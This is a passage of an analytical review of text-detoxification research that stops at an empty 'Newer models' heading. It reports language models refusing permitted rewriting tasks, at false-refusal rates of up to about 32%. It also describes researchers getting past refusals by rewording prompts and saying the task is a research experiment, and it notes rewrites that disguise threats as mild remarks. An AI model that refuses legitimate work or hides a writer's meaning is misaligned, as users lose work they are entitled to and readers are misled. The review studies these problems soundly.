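The difference is consistent with the workers' edits, which seldom involved common swear words in the Jigsaw comments. Workers could often make a Reddit comment acceptable by removing its swear word, but they more often had to rephrase the point of a Jigsaw comment. Although they wrote slightly more rewrites for the Jigsaw sentences than for the others, far more of the Jigsaw rewrites failed the checks.

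The classifier may have widened the gap. Logacheva and colleagues trained it on Jigsaw data, so it could have been unusually confident about Jigsaw comments with no swear words, including harmless ones. This would raise the Jigsaw share without making the toxic comments any harder to rewrite.

Dementieva and colleagues give a similar explanation for the differences between languages in *MultiParaDetox*. The Ukrainian team searched for tweets with obscene words and left only 21% of them without a rewrite. More of the Spanish data came from hate speech research, and 53% had no rewrite. Annotators can often replace an obscene word, but a post that researchers selected as hate speech may contain nothing except the hateful claim.

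The share can be high even when text is selected for rude words. The Japanese team also searched for listed words and left 83% without a rewrite. One likely reason for the difference is that the Ukrainian team accepted only sentences in which toxic keywords made up less than half of the text. The Chinese team set the same limit, and its share is also low, even though its comments were about sensitive subjects such as race and gender. The Japanese team reported no such limit, so a forum post consisting of one insult could pass its filter, and such a post has no other content to keep in a rewrite.

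Hate speech labels are also an imperfect predictor of whether a sentence can be detoxified. The German data included hate speech, and 69% of the sentences had no rewrite. The Hindi data excluded hate speech, but 57% still had no rewrite. The Arabic team used several hate speech datasets, and the share was 44%. The teams followed different procedures, so some of these differences may be due to how readily annotators gave up.

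De Ruvo and colleagues found that hate labels did not reliably show which Italian tweets could be detoxified. One tweet they considered impossible to detoxify said that a woman and her mentality disgusted the writer, and ended by telling her to die. A second tweet, labelled not hateful in its dataset, used obscene language to praise somebody as a legend. A filter that selected hateful tweets would keep the first and lose the second, although the second is much easier to rewrite.

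Their Wikipedia data suggest that how comments are annotated matters as much as where they come from. They selected 200 toxic comments at random, without filtering by severity, reported rewriting all 200, and mentioned no replacements. Three experts discussed the rewrites together and could delete toxic words as a last resort, whereas the English crowd workers earned a fraction of a cent per sentence. With enough effort and a lenient rule, annotators can probably produce some rewrite for most comments, but the number of rewrites does not show how much of the meaning they kept.

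More toxic sentences also receive the label more often, at least from the model that filtered the French data. It removed about half of the Reddit sentences with a Perspective score of 75 or more out of 100, but only 22% of those between 50 and 75. Yet annotators rated 57% of the sentences in the newer Tatar corpus as highly toxic and still rewrote them. Highly toxic sentences in that corpus typically contained open profanity, which can make a sentence sound much worse without making it harder to rewrite.

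### What the counts say about toxic text in general

These teams usually started with text that other researchers had collected, then selected short sentences with particular words, labels or scores. None of them took a random sample of the toxic messages on a platform, so an average of the percentages in the table would describe only the mix of datasets that happened to be available.

It is unclear whether the table overstates or understates the share of non-detoxifiable messages. The competition left out implicit toxicity, which Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, take to include coded hate speech. Such messages often have no rude word to remove, so including them would probably raise the share. But datasets built to study hate speech may contain too little casual swearing between friends, which is usually easy to rewrite, and including more of it would lower the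 share.

The mix of toxic messages on a platform can greatly affect the share that has no rewrite. For example, two platforms might have the same two kinds of toxic message, one with the Ukrainian share of 21% and the other with the German share of 69%. If four fifths of the toxic messages on the first platform were of the Ukrainian kind, 31% would have no rewrite. If four fifths on the second were of the German kind, 59% would have none. The results would differ this much even if annotators judged each message the same way on both platforms.

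In research datasets where annotators could decline to rewrite toxic sentences, at least a fifth of the sentences usually ended up without a rewrite, and often more than half did. Some of these sentences were non-detoxifiable, but how many is unknown.

To measure the share of toxic posts that receive the label on one platform, a study would need to start with a random sample of everything people posted there during a fixed period. The sample should include posts that moderators later removed, since the worst messages may disappear first. Annotators should also see the conversation around each post, because a sentence that looks like a threat on its own may be an obvious joke in context.

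They would then need to use a written definition to judge whether each post was toxic before considering whether it could be rewritten. At least two people should independently try to rewrite every toxic post. They should have a stated rule for how much of the meaning must survive and receive the same pay whether or not they succeed. If they all give up, another person should try. The researchers could then publish separate counts for harmless posts, unclear posts, failed rewrites and non-detoxifiable messages.

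If the true share of toxic posts that receive the label were about 20%, estimating it to within two percentage points with 95% confidence would take 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.02², or about 1,540 toxic posts. If one post in fifty were toxic, annotators would have to read about 77,000 randomly chosen posts to find that many.

To reduce the work, researchers could score all the posts with a toxicity classifier, sample heavily from those with high scores and lightly from the rest, and then weight the results to match the whole platform. They would still have to sample some low-scoring posts, because these may include politely worded threats or hateful claims.

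## Whether software can recognise these messages

A platform cannot have several people try to rewrite every toxic post, so a rewriter that treats non-detoxifiable messages differently needs software to find them. *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) introduced DetoxLLM, the first system for this problem. Its detector sorted about 83% of test cases correctly. However, the test has serious flaws, and even at 83% accuracy, many of the system's warnings would be wrong in ordinary use.

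### How DetoxLLM works

DetoxLLM rewrites every toxic message it receives, including those with no faithful rewrite. It first generates a short explanation of why the message is toxic, then a non-toxic version. A separate program, the paraphrase detector, compares that version with the original. If their meanings seem to differ, the user sees the rewrite with a warning that the meaning may have changed.

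The rewriter is a version of the language model LLaMA-2, and the detector is a much smaller model, BERT. Khondaker and colleagues trained both on pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts that they generated with ChatGPT. They kept non-detoxifiable texts in the training data, each paired with a non-toxic text that changed the meaning. The rewriter therefore learned to produce non-toxic text for any input, and the system depends on the detector to flag rewrites that have changed the meaning.

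ChatGPT also labelled whether the two texts in each training pair meant the same thing, and some of its labels were lenient. In one published pair, the toxic text calls a parliamentary reply by India's home minister worthless and insincere, and accuses him of incompetence. The non-toxic text only mentions that he replied. ChatGPT labelled the two as equivalent, although the criticism was the point of the post. With enough labels like this, the detector would learn not to flag rewrites that delete the writer's opinion.

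The detector also judges only one rewrite at a time, so a warning doesn't show that the message can't be detoxified. Khondaker and colleagues tested several models on 15 sentences containing partly disguised swear words. One was an order to delete a page and shut up, which one model rewrote as "Please remove the page and turn off the computer." A good detector should warn that this changes the meaning, but the message is easy to detoxify. DetoxLLM's own rewriter produced "Please remove the page and kindly remain silent."

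A warning is therefore weak evidence that a message is non-detoxifiable. Several failed attempts, preferably by different models, would be stronger evidence. The competition system that Dang and D'Elia built in 2025 generates three rewrites of each sentence and keeps the best, but it chooses by comparing them with a human rewrite, which a new post would not have.

### The detector test

Khondaker and colleagues tested the detector on two groups of sentences from *ParaDetox*. The first group had human rewrites, and the researchers counted each rewrite as having the same meaning as the original. The second group consisted of sentences that workers had said they could not rewrite. DetoxLLM's rewriter produced a non-toxic version of each, and the researchers counted every version as changing the meaning, because no person had managed a faithful one.

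The detector classified 82.7% of the pairs correctly. The best general paraphrase detector, a BERT model trained on ordinary sentence pairs, classified 79.3% correctly. In a test of 1,000 pairs, that is a difference of 34.

Three of the other general detectors scored between 29% and 36%. Guessing would score 50% if half the pairs matched, so these detectors' answers were probably reversed, perhaps because somebody mixed up which output meant "same". Reversing the answers would raise the lowest score from 29% to 71%, which is still behind the leaders, so correcting a mix-up would not change the top of the ranking.

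A more serious problem is that people wrote all the rewrites in the first group and a machine wrote all those in the second. The crowd workers made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average. DetoxLLM's rewriter rephrases much more, even when this is unnecessary. On the *ParaDetox* test sentences, all of which have an acceptable rewrite, its output scored 0.59 for similarity to the originals. Logacheva and colleagues reported 0.77 for the human rewrites, using the same similarity model.

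A detector could therefore do well by treating every heavily reworded pair as a change in meaning. DetoxLLM's detector did not train on these test pairs, so it cannot have learned from them to tell human writing from machine writing. But it may have learned from ChatGPT's pairs that heavy rewording usually goes with a change in meaning. The general BERT model, which had no special training on toxic text, came within four points. This suggests simple clues such as shared words are enough for much of the test.

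A fairer test would add machine rewrites that people judged faithful and human rewrites that changed the meaning. Such human rewrites should already be available, because the *ParaDetox* team released the results of its content check. *Text Detoxification with Parallel Data* recommends those results for training a paraphrase detector.

The second group may include sentences that can be rewritten without changing their meaning, because workers skipped sentences for several reasons. Khondaker and colleagues describe their sample as toxic but do not mention removing such sentences. Suppose the sample included "Ignorant to me means without knowledge", which workers had skipped as harmless. The rewriter could return it almost unchanged, and the detector would be marked wrong for correctly finding that the meaning had survived. The same would happen if the rewriter produced a good version of a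 sentence that workers had given up on too early, such as the complaint that Lockheed "wants canada to buy its crap".

Mistakes of this kind lower the detector's measured accuracy, but the difference between human and machine writing probably raises it, so the true accuracy could be higher or lower than 82.7%.

### How often a warning would be right

Even if the 82.7% is correct, the value of a warning depends on how common non-detoxifiable messages are. Suppose the detector is right 82.7% of the time about both kinds of message, and a platform runs 1,000 toxic messages through it:

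| Non-detoxifiable share | Correct warnings | False warnings | Missed messages | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 248 | 121 | 52 | 67% |
| 20% | 165 | 138 | 35 | 54% |
| 10% | 83 | 156 | 17 | 35% |

If *p* is the non-detoxifiable share of messages and *a* is the software's accuracy, the proportion of warnings that are correct is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)). This proportion falls as *p* falls because there are more detoxifiable messages that can trigger false warnings.

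The share of non-detoxifiable messages might be 13% or 27% for the English *ParaDetox* inputs, in which case 42% or 64% of the detector's warnings would be right, respectively. If the share is 10%, the detector would need to be about 97% accurate for 80% of its warnings to be right.

Developers could also set the detector to warn only when its confidence is high. This would reduce false warnings, but more threats and hateful claims would reach readers as mild remarks with no warning. Whether this is worthwhile depends on who reads the rewrite and whether they can still see the original.

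### What human raters thought of the rewrites

Khondaker and colleagues also asked four fluent English speakers to rate rewrites of 200 texts from their dataset, with two people rating each text. The raters first decided whether the text could be detoxified. If it could, they graded the rewrite from A to D. The top two grades required a rewrite to be non-toxic and keep the full meaning.

DetoxLLM's rewriter earned an A or B for 67.5% of the detoxifiable texts, compared with 40.6% for the model trained on *ParaDetox* and 65.6% for a third model. These percentages are consistent with a total of 160 detoxifiable texts, which would leave 40 texts, or 20%, that the raters thought could not be detoxified. The texts came from the project's own dataset, so 20% is not an estimate of how common such texts are on any platform.

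Another weakness of the warnings is that a poor rewrite of a detoxifiable text can trigger one. If 160 texts were detoxifiable, the rewriter fell short of a B on 52 of them, often presumably because it had lost some of the meaning. A perfect detector could then have warned about as many as 52 detoxifiable texts as well as the 40 non-detoxifiable ones. Each warning would have been right about the rewrite, but as few as 43% would have concerned a non-detoxifiable message. A better rewriter would make the warnings more informative even with the same detector.

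The raters gave each rewrite of a non-detoxifiable text one of only two grades, N (good) or T (bad). A rewrite got an N if it was non-toxic, fluent and based on the input, even if the meaning had changed. It got a T if it was toxic, copied the input, had major errors or was a general statement declining the task. DetoxLLM's rewriter produced 55% less toxic output on these texts than the *ParaDetox* model.

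This scheme puts a refusal in the same category as a toxic reply. That makes sense for DetoxLLM, since the system always rewrites messages and the detector warns the user. But the raters graded only the rewrites, so the results do not show whether the warnings appeared when they should have.

The scheme also makes a rewrite's grade depend heavily on whether the rater first judges the message detoxifiable. In one of the published examples, the writer complains that their account was suspended after they told a politician to kill herself. In DetoxLLM's rewrite, the writer "expressed some strong opinions towards a politician". A rater who thought the message detoxifiable should grade this poorly because it hides what the writer did, but one who thought it non-detoxifiable could give it the good grade.

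The raters' overall agreement score was 0.67. Some of their disagreements were probably about which texts could be detoxified, but there is no separate figure for that decision.

### Why the joint score never favours abstaining

Researchers usually compare rewriters automatically with a joint score. Logacheva and colleagues calculate it as

J = STA × SIM × FL

where each part runs from 0 to 1. STA, short for style transfer accuracy, is the share of outputs that a classifier considers non-toxic. SIM measures content preservation. A language model converts the original and the rewrite into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and SIM is high if the two lists are close. FL is the share of outputs that another classifier considers fluent.

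Because the joint score is a product, a rewriter has to do reasonably well on all three parts. A program that copied its input scored 1.0 for similarity and 0.91 for fluency, but its joint score was 0.02 because nearly all of its output was still toxic.

Multiplication works well for comparing rewrites, but it gives no credit for correctly declining to write one. Here are three possible responses to "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives", with made-up but plausible scores:

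| Response | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "I can't rewrite this without changing what it claims." | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| "Feminists often put their careers before their families." | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Only the second response is both accurate and inoffensive, but the third scores three times as high despite attributing a different opinion to the writer. An empty reply would score no higher than the second, because it preserves no content. Developers who choose models by their joint score will therefore favour those that always produce a plausible rewrite.

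The effect is visible in DetoxLLM's own tests on posts from seven sources that its rewriter had not trained on. LLaMA-2 Chat, an ordinary chat model, often replied with an apology instead of a rewrite:

| Model | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat | 98% | 20% | 99% | 20% |
| DetoxLLM's rewriter | 96% | 58% | 98% | 55% |
| Model trained on *ParaDetox* | 68% | 82% | 91% | 50% |

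An apology lowers the similarity score in the same way whether the message was a threat or a rude remark about the weather. The chat model's 20% therefore doesn't show how many of its apologies were justified.

### Similar wording and changed meaning

The similarity score is also a poor guide to whether a rewrite kept the meaning. CondBERT, an older program that replaces toxic words one at a time, scored 0.77 for similarity in the tests by Logacheva and colleagues, the same as the human rewrites. But when assessors read a sample of its output, they judged that only 25% of the sentences had kept their content. For example, CondBERT kept most of the words in a comment that several economies were "still sh\*t", but removed the criticism by saying that they "still exist today".

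BERTScore, another common measure of similarity, has a different weakness in that it scores apologies almost as high as rewrites. In DetoxLLM's tests, it gave DetoxLLM's rewrites 88 out of 100 and the chat model's replies 84, although many of those replies were apologies. A score in the high eighties therefore does not necessarily indicate a close paraphrase.

Multiplying the three scores into a joint score does not solve the problem. Logacheva and colleagues found almost no correlation between the automatic joint score and the human one. Their own model even scored slightly higher than the human rewrites on the automatic joint score, at 0.68 against 0.66.

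### Test sets without difficult messages

Better measures would still not detect the failure if the test contained no non-detoxifiable messages. Logacheva and colleagues checked their 671 test sentences by hand and removed any that could not be detoxified, which was sensible because each sentence needed a good human rewrite for comparison. But a model's score on such a test does not depend on whether it recognises threats or turns them into friendly advice.

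The 2025 competition's rules also excluded these messages, and its scoring formula requires a human rewrite. According to Dang and D'Elia, 40% of the similarity score comes from comparing the output with the toxic original and 60% from comparing it with the human rewrite. The second comparison can't be made for a message that has no acceptable rewrite.

Khondaker and colleagues ran their models on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hate speech that often contains no rude words. Many of these texts probably have no faithful rewrite, so they would have been a good test of the warnings, but the researchers measured only how toxic the outputs were and how closely they resembled the inputs.

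A better benchmark would include non-detoxifiable messages and let systems abstain by answering that no rewrite is possible. It could give 1 point for correctly abstaining, the usual joint score for rewriting a detoxifiable message, and 0 for making the wrong choice. If a system's rewrites of detoxifiable messages average 0.68 and *p* is the probability that a message is non-detoxifiable, abstaining earns *p* on average and rewriting earns 0.68(1 − *p*). The system should therefore abstain when *p* is above about 40%. A benchmark could give less credit for abstaining if its designers worried more about losing rewritable posts.

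### Newer checks of meaning

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* is the largest recent comparison of automatic measures. TextDetox's research code page, *Multilingual Text Detoxification*, lists it as a paper for the 2026 language resources conference LREC. The comparison tests which measures agree with native speakers' judgments of whether each rewrite kept the meaning of the original, using about 16,600 rewrites by 20 systems in nine languages.

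The usual joint score agreed least with human judgments in every language. The replacements that did better use a human rewrite, and so does XCOMET, a translation-quality model that the paper recommends for checking content. These measures are useful for ranking systems in a competition, but a platform cannot use them on a new post, which has no human rewrite.

A fine-tuned version of the language model Llama 3.1 looks more practical, because it can compare an original directly with its rewrite. On content, it agreed with people best, or close to best, in every language except Spanish and Ukrainian. The researchers trained it on output from 14 systems and tested it on output from the other six. But all the systems rewrote the same 100 sentences in each language, so the training data included human judgments on other rewrites of the test sentences. The model might do less well on new messages.

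The paper also tested six general language models as judges, including GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3. In six of the nine languages, a measure based on embeddings agreed with people on content better than any of these models did. The six models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about what a current model could do.

A prompt for these judges also sets a standard for keeping the meaning by example. It pairs a sentence calling a political party "a gang of idiots" with a rewrite saying that its members "just dont know their stuff", and labels the two as different in meaning. ChatGPT's label on the home minister pair was far more forgiving. Two detectors trained to these standards would disagree about many rewrites even if each applied its own standard correctly.

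Other recent work checks whether rewrites keep the writer's attitude. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) treats anger, sarcasm and dissatisfaction as part of what a message means. It provides 1,556 toxic texts with rewrites that keep the emotion, and reports that even the strongest models tested tended to write versions that were too polite. A customer's furious complaint about a late delivery can reach the company as a gentle enquiry. El-Haj similarly runs three Arabic sentiment models on detoxified posts, since a post can stay negative without being abusive.

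A sentiment check should catch a rewrite that turns a complaint into praise, but it would miss many other changes to what a message says. For example, rewriting "I'll break your windows" as "I'm very upset with you" removes the threat, but both sentences are negative.

### Deciding before rewriting

*To Paraphrase or Not* (Ke, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates whether a toxic comment is detoxifiable before rewriting it. The system paraphrases the comments it judges detoxifiable and filters out the rest. This avoids presenting a softened threat as if it were the writer's own message. But wrongly filtering out a comment is worse than a false warning from DetoxLLM, because there is no rewrite that could reveal the mistake.

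The system's discriminator, which makes this first decision, is unsupervised, so it does not learn from examples that people have labelled as detoxifiable or not. The *ParaDetox* team's "cannot rewrite" entries could supply such examples, but nobody appears to have published a classifier trained on them. The team's project page lists only two rewriting models, one English and one Russian, and Khondaker and colleagues used the entries to test their detector, not to train it.

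Anyone building a classifier for these messages would first have to remove the entries that workers skipped as harmless or unclear, or the classifier would learn to recognise those too. They would also need to balance the sources, because Jigsaw sentences ended up without a rewrite far more often than Reddit ones, and a classifier could look accurate just by recognising which source a sentence came from.

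## Why a model's refusal is not proof of impossibility

A language model may refuse to rewrite a toxic message because its developers trained it to avoid offensive material, even when the message has a good rewrite. Asking a model to rewrite thousands of toxic messages and labeling every one it refuses as non-detoxifiable would therefore produce unreliable labels, though it would take little work.

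### Four combinations of message and reply

Whether a message has a faithful rewrite and whether a model agrees to attempt one are separate facts, so there are four combinations:

| | The model rewrites | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A faithful rewrite exists** | A French speaker insults someone and adds "I fell!"; the rewrite is "I'm the one who fell!" | The model apologises instead of rewriting "the police dont have time for this crap" |
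| **No faithful rewrite exists** | The one-word Arabic insult "Donkeys" becomes "Your behaviour is unacceptable and frustrating" | The model apologises instead of rewriting "If you give evidence on Monday, I'll break your windows" |

The French rewrite was published in *SynthDetoxM* and the Arabic one in El-Haj. The two refusals are invented. Both could read "Sorry, I cannot assist with that", although the first is a mistake and the second at least avoids misreporting a threat.

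The word "cannot" in a model's refusal can be misleading. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories. These include "cannot" refusals, where the model lacks the information or ability to do the task, and "should not" refusals, where the request seems unsafe or improper. A *ParaDetox* worker who ticked "removing the offence will change the meaning" was giving a "cannot" reason. When a chatbot apologises for not rewriting an insult, that is usually a "should not" refusal, even if it uses the word "cannot". A refusal can belong to several categories, so a model might decline to rewrite a threat for both reasons.

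A model's willingness to rewrite a message is also poor evidence that a faithful rewrite exists. *GPT-DETOX* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on a comment whose writer wished to spit "unvaccinated saliva" on the reader and the reader's family. The model reversed the writer's intention under every prompt. The comment came from *APPDIA*, so experts had presumably found a rewrite they accepted. The model's failure therefore does not show that a faithful rewrite was impossible, and a refusal would not have shown it either.

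### The posts that GPT-4o mini would not rewrite

*LLM in the Loop* treats some refusals as a sign that detoxification is impossible. Its corpus, ParaDeHate, started from 11,905 posts labelled as hate speech in four earlier datasets. About half came from CreHate, from which the team took only posts that annotators in all of its five regions had considered hateful.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, did the three jobs that crowd workers had done for *ParaDetox*: rewriting, checking the meaning and checking for toxicity. It often refused the first job:

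| Stage | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Given to the model | 11,905 | 100% |
| Refused at first | 4,103 | 34% |
| Rewritten after a second prompt | 474 | 4% |
| Still refused, and dropped | 3,629 | 30% |
| In the finished corpus | 8,276 | 70% |

The paper suggests that texts the model still refuses "may be either semantically meaningless or inherently irredeemable in terms of toxicity". It compares dropping these texts to *ParaDetox* workers declining to rewrite some sentences. The comparison is weak because those workers had an option to decline and could give a reason, whereas GPT-4o mini had no such option. An apology that mentions only safety doesn't show whether the meaning would have survived a rewrite.

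The same paper contains evidence that GPT-4o mini refuses texts that people can rewrite. Before choosing a model, the team tested GPT-4o mini and the larger GPT-4o on 20 toxic sentences from *ParaDetox*, a corpus with sentences for which crowd workers had already produced accepted rewrites. GPT-4o mini refused four of the 20 and GPT-4o refused six. The sample is tiny, so GPT-4o mini's true refusal rate on such sentences could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

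The refusal rate alone therefore cannot reveal how many of the hateful posts were non-detoxifiable. Let *p* be the share of posts with no faithful rewrite, *a* the refusal rate for posts that have one, and *b* the refusal rate for posts that don't. Then

overall refusal rate = *a*(1 − *p*) + *bp*

The model refused 34% of all posts at the first attempt. Suppose it refused 20% of the detoxifiable posts, as in the small test. If it also refused every non-detoxifiable post, then 18% of all posts were non-detoxifiable. If it refused only half of the non-detoxifiable posts, they made up 48% of the total. Both values fit the published counts equally well.

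### Checks that removed nothing

Subtracting the 3,629 dropped posts from 11,905 leaves 8,276, the size of the finished corpus, so every post that the model did not refuse ended up in ParaDeHate. Under the method, however, a rewrite should be discarded if it changes the meaning or is still toxic. *LLM in the Loop* reports no such discards and does not explain why there were none.

Perhaps every rewrite passed, or the team replaced failed rewrites until they passed, or it left the checks out of the final selection. A perfect record would be surprising, because GPT-4o mini did not approve everything when the team tried the same checks on *ParaDetox* sentences. There the team compared the model's verdicts on meaning with a similarity program's and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and it would have been zero if the model had always answered "yes".

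The finished ParaDeHate corpus also contains rewrites that a careful check should have caught. A separate classifier labeled about 2% of the corpus's rewrites as toxic. The misleading rewrite of the post about Maxine Waters is also in the corpus.

If the checks removed nothing, the 3,629 missing posts are missing only because GPT-4o mini refused to rewrite them. Using them as examples of non-detoxifiable text, and the other 8,276 as examples of detoxifiable text, would then train a classifier to predict GPT-4o mini's refusals.

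### Counting every refusal as a mistake

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, start from the opposite assumption. They gave nine models toxic texts from three English datasets with the instruction "Detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning". Refusal rates ran from about 3% to 32%:

| Dataset | Texts | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
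|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (tweets) | About 20,000 | 2.7% (Qwen3 30B) | 16.9% (Mistral) |
| *ParaDetox* | About 15,000 | 3.7% (Mixtral) | 20.1% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| HateXplain (posts from Twitter and Gab) | About 12,000 | Not given in the text | 32.5% (Mixtral) |

Mixtral refused least often on ParaDetox and most often on HateXplain. On ParaDetox, Gemma 3 must have refused at least 16 of every 100 texts that Mixtral rewrote. Both models received the same texts, so the difference in refusals came from the models.

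The *ParaDetox* figures are also the best evidence that many refusals are mistakes, because the toxic sentences in its published pairs have human rewrites. But the released training data has rewrites for only 11,939 toxic sentences, and the test data is much smaller, so a set of about 15,000 texts probably contained repeats or some sentences from outside the published pairs.

Im and colleagues define a false refusal formally. For an input *x*, which consists of an instruction and a text, *g*(*x*) is 1 if the instruction is improper, such as a request to endorse hatred, and 0 if it is harmless. *M*(*x*) is the model's reply, and *r* is 1 if that reply is a refusal. The false refusals are

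F = {*x* : *g*(*x*) = 0 and *r*(*M*(*x*)) = 1}

and the correct refusals are

C = {*x* : *g*(*x*) = 1 and *r*(*M*(*x*)) = 1}

A request to detoxify a text is harmless however toxic the text is, so *g*(*x*) was 0 for every input in the experiment, and no refusal could count as correct. If a model declined to rewrite the threat to break a witness's windows, and explained accurately that any polite version would either still be a threat or hide it, the reply would be a false refusal under this definition.

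This definition suits the study's purpose, which was to test whether safety training makes models reject a harmless request. A model that apologises because the text is offensive has misunderstood the request, even if the text has no faithful rewrite. But the definition can't distinguish that apology from a sound judgment about meaning. Distinguishing them would require another function, *e*(*x*), equal to 1 if the text has a faithful rewrite and 0 otherwise. A refusal with *g*(*x*) = 0 would still be false if *e*(*x*) = 1, but could be correct if *e*(*x*) = 0 and the model gave the right reason.

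The rates also include what Im and colleagues call partial refusals, where the model rewrites the text but adds unnecessary safety or moral advice. It is fair to count a lecture on kindness against a model, but the category might also include a note such as "this version leaves out the threat", which is important for the user to know.

Another language model, Phi-4, classified the replies as refusals or non-refusals. It agreed with the consensus of two human annotators on 87% of a sample of 200 replies, half of which it had flagged as refusals. Its errors matter most when the reported refusal rate is low. If 5% of the replies it did not flag were refusals, a reported rate of 3.7% could correspond to a true rate of about 8.5%.

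### Nationality, religion and politics

Im and colleagues also measured which subjects models refused most often. For each subject, they divided its share of the refused texts by its share of the whole dataset, so a ratio of 1 means models refused texts on that subject about as often as other texts. Averaged over the nine models, the ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideologies and 0.81 for gender and sex.

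They interpret these ratios as bias in the models. That may be right, but the ratios would look the same if texts about nationality were more often non-detoxifiable. "All Germans are thieves" has no rude word to delete, and its whole claim is contempt for a nationality. Texts in the gender category may more often contain a passing sexist insult that a rewriter can remove.

Their other results also fit both explanations. Refused texts usually had higher toxicity scores than their dataset's average. Swear words were a weaker trigger, and only about 20% of the refused HateXplain texts contained one. A model that overreacts to any mention of a group would produce this pattern, as would one that correctly detects hateful claims made in ordinary words.

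Changing only the name of the group would help separate the two explanations. If a model rewrote "All Germans are thieves" but refused the same sentence about Mexicans, the difference could not come from whether the claim can be detoxified.

### Two readings of the same apology

Yuan and Färber co-wrote both papers, which appeared about seven months apart. One treats persistent refusals as possible evidence that a text has no rewrite, while the other treats every refusal as an error. *LLM in the Loop* uses both ideas. It attributes the first round of refusals to "exaggerated safety behaviors", but suggests that the texts still refused after a second prompt may be irredeemable.

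A refusal under the second prompt does not prove that a post has no faithful rewrite, because the wording of a request can affect whether a model refuses but not whether such a rewrite exists. GPT-4o mini refused 34% of the ParaDeHate posts at first, yet Im and colleagues report a rate of about 12% for the same model on HateXplain. The prompt may explain only part of the gap, since Im and colleagues kept offensive posts as well as hateful ones, which probably made their texts milder on average. They also reduced their refusal rate considerably.

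If developers treat a model's refusal as proof that a message can't be detoxified without changing what it says, their corpora will lose messages that people could have rewritten, especially those about subjects that models avoid. But treating every refusal as an error will train models to rewrite anything, including a threat.

### The comparison that would decide

Researchers could test how well a model's refusal indicates that a message cannot be detoxified by giving the model two sets of toxic sentences, one that people had rewritten acceptably and one that people had judged impossible to rewrite. If the model refused both sets at the same rate, a refusal would not indicate whether a message can be detoxified. If it refused the second set much more often, refusals would be useful evidence, though not proof. For example, if it refused 15% of the first set and 60% of the second, and a fifth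 of messages were non-detoxifiable, half of all refusals would concern messages that had no faithful rewrite.

Much of the material already exists. The *ParaDetox* pairs could supply the first set, and *en non detoxified*, a public dataset of sentences the project's workers declined to rewrite, could supply the second. Researchers would have to keep only the entries marked as toxic in content and ask new annotators to confirm them. They should also match the two sets for toxicity score. Otherwise a model that refused the most toxic sentences could appear to recognise sentences that cannot be detoxified.

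The model should also be able to choose between "I can't do this without changing the meaning" and "I won't do this", because an apology doesn't show which one applies. The model's stated reason might be wrong, but researchers could check whether the first answer matched the human labels better than the second.

No published study appears to have made this comparison. The 20-sentence trial in *LLM in the Loop* and the *ParaDetox* results from Im and colleagues give estimates of *a*, but neither paper measures *b*. PAN's competition data can't supply it either, because the organisers tried to pick sentences that could be detoxified. Khondaker and colleagues used sentences that workers had declined to rewrite, but they tested whether a detector flagged changes in meaning, not whether a model refused.

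Researchers could estimate what share of the 3,629 posts dropped from ParaDeHate can be faithfully rewritten. They could draw 200 at random and pay people to try to rewrite them, with the same pay whether or not they succeed. The estimate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points.

### Corpora that leave no way to abstain

Other model-written corpora remove refusals instead of interpreting them. Nine open models wrote the 16,000 pairs in *SynthDetoxM*, which covers German, French, Spanish and Russian. Its prompt, adapted from one by Khondaker and colleagues, requires the model to output only the rewritten text and to make it completely non-toxic. A model that follows it cannot answer that no faithful rewrite exists.

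Models sometimes refused anyway, so the team trained a classifier to find and remove refusals. The team then ran a separate test for what it calls non-detoxifiable examples, those whose toxicity score falls by less than half after rewriting. An example whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 counts as non-detoxifiable, since the reduction is only 44%.

This gives "non-detoxifiable" yet another meaning. The test measures only whether a particular model removed enough toxicity, not whether the meaning survived. A rude complaint about a late train would fail if the model left a swear word in. A death threat would pass if the model turned it into "Have a nice day", because almost no toxicity would remain. The team also ranked candidates by similarity to the original, which should rank such a rewrite lower but would not label the threat non-detoxifiable.

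The finished corpus contains rewrites of messages that had little to preserve. In one Russian pair, "I'm a man and you are sh\*t" becomes "I'm a man, and you're wrong", which adds a disagreement that the original doesn't mention. The prompts encouraged this kind of softening by example. One human-written pair in them changed a statement that a woman's husband should be impaled into one that he should be severely punished.

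El-Haj went further to make sure that every post in the Arabic corpus AraDetox had a rewrite. During a pilot on 100 posts, El-Haj revised the prompt, partly to reduce refusals. If GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash still refused, El-Haj treated the refusal as an invalid output and generated the rewrite again, explaining where necessary that the task was part of a research experiment.

El-Haj also rejected descriptions written as an outside observer, such as "The speaker appears unhappy with the government's stance". This fit the aim of writing in the message author's own voice, but it excluded the one kind of output that can accurately report a hateful claim without asserting it.

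Models produced rewrites after refusing, which suggests that many of the refusals had nothing to do with impossibility, but does not show that the rewrites were faithful. One post reads "Eat sh\*t, with my love", and GPT-5's version in Modern Standard Arabic reads "With all due respect, I disagree with you". Another post calls atheists cows. In GPT-5's version, some atheists argue illogically about "these issues", which weakens a claim about all atheists and adds a debate that the post never mentioned.

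Three native speakers checked the rewrites of 300 posts. Depending on the model and the variety of Arabic, they judged that 86% to 93% of the rewrites kept the meaning, but that 12% to 25% introduced new content. Some rewrites may have lost the meaning because the post has no faithful detoxified version, and others because the model failed to find one. The published results don't separate these cases, and neither El-Haj nor *SynthDetoxM* reports how often the models refused.

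### Newer models

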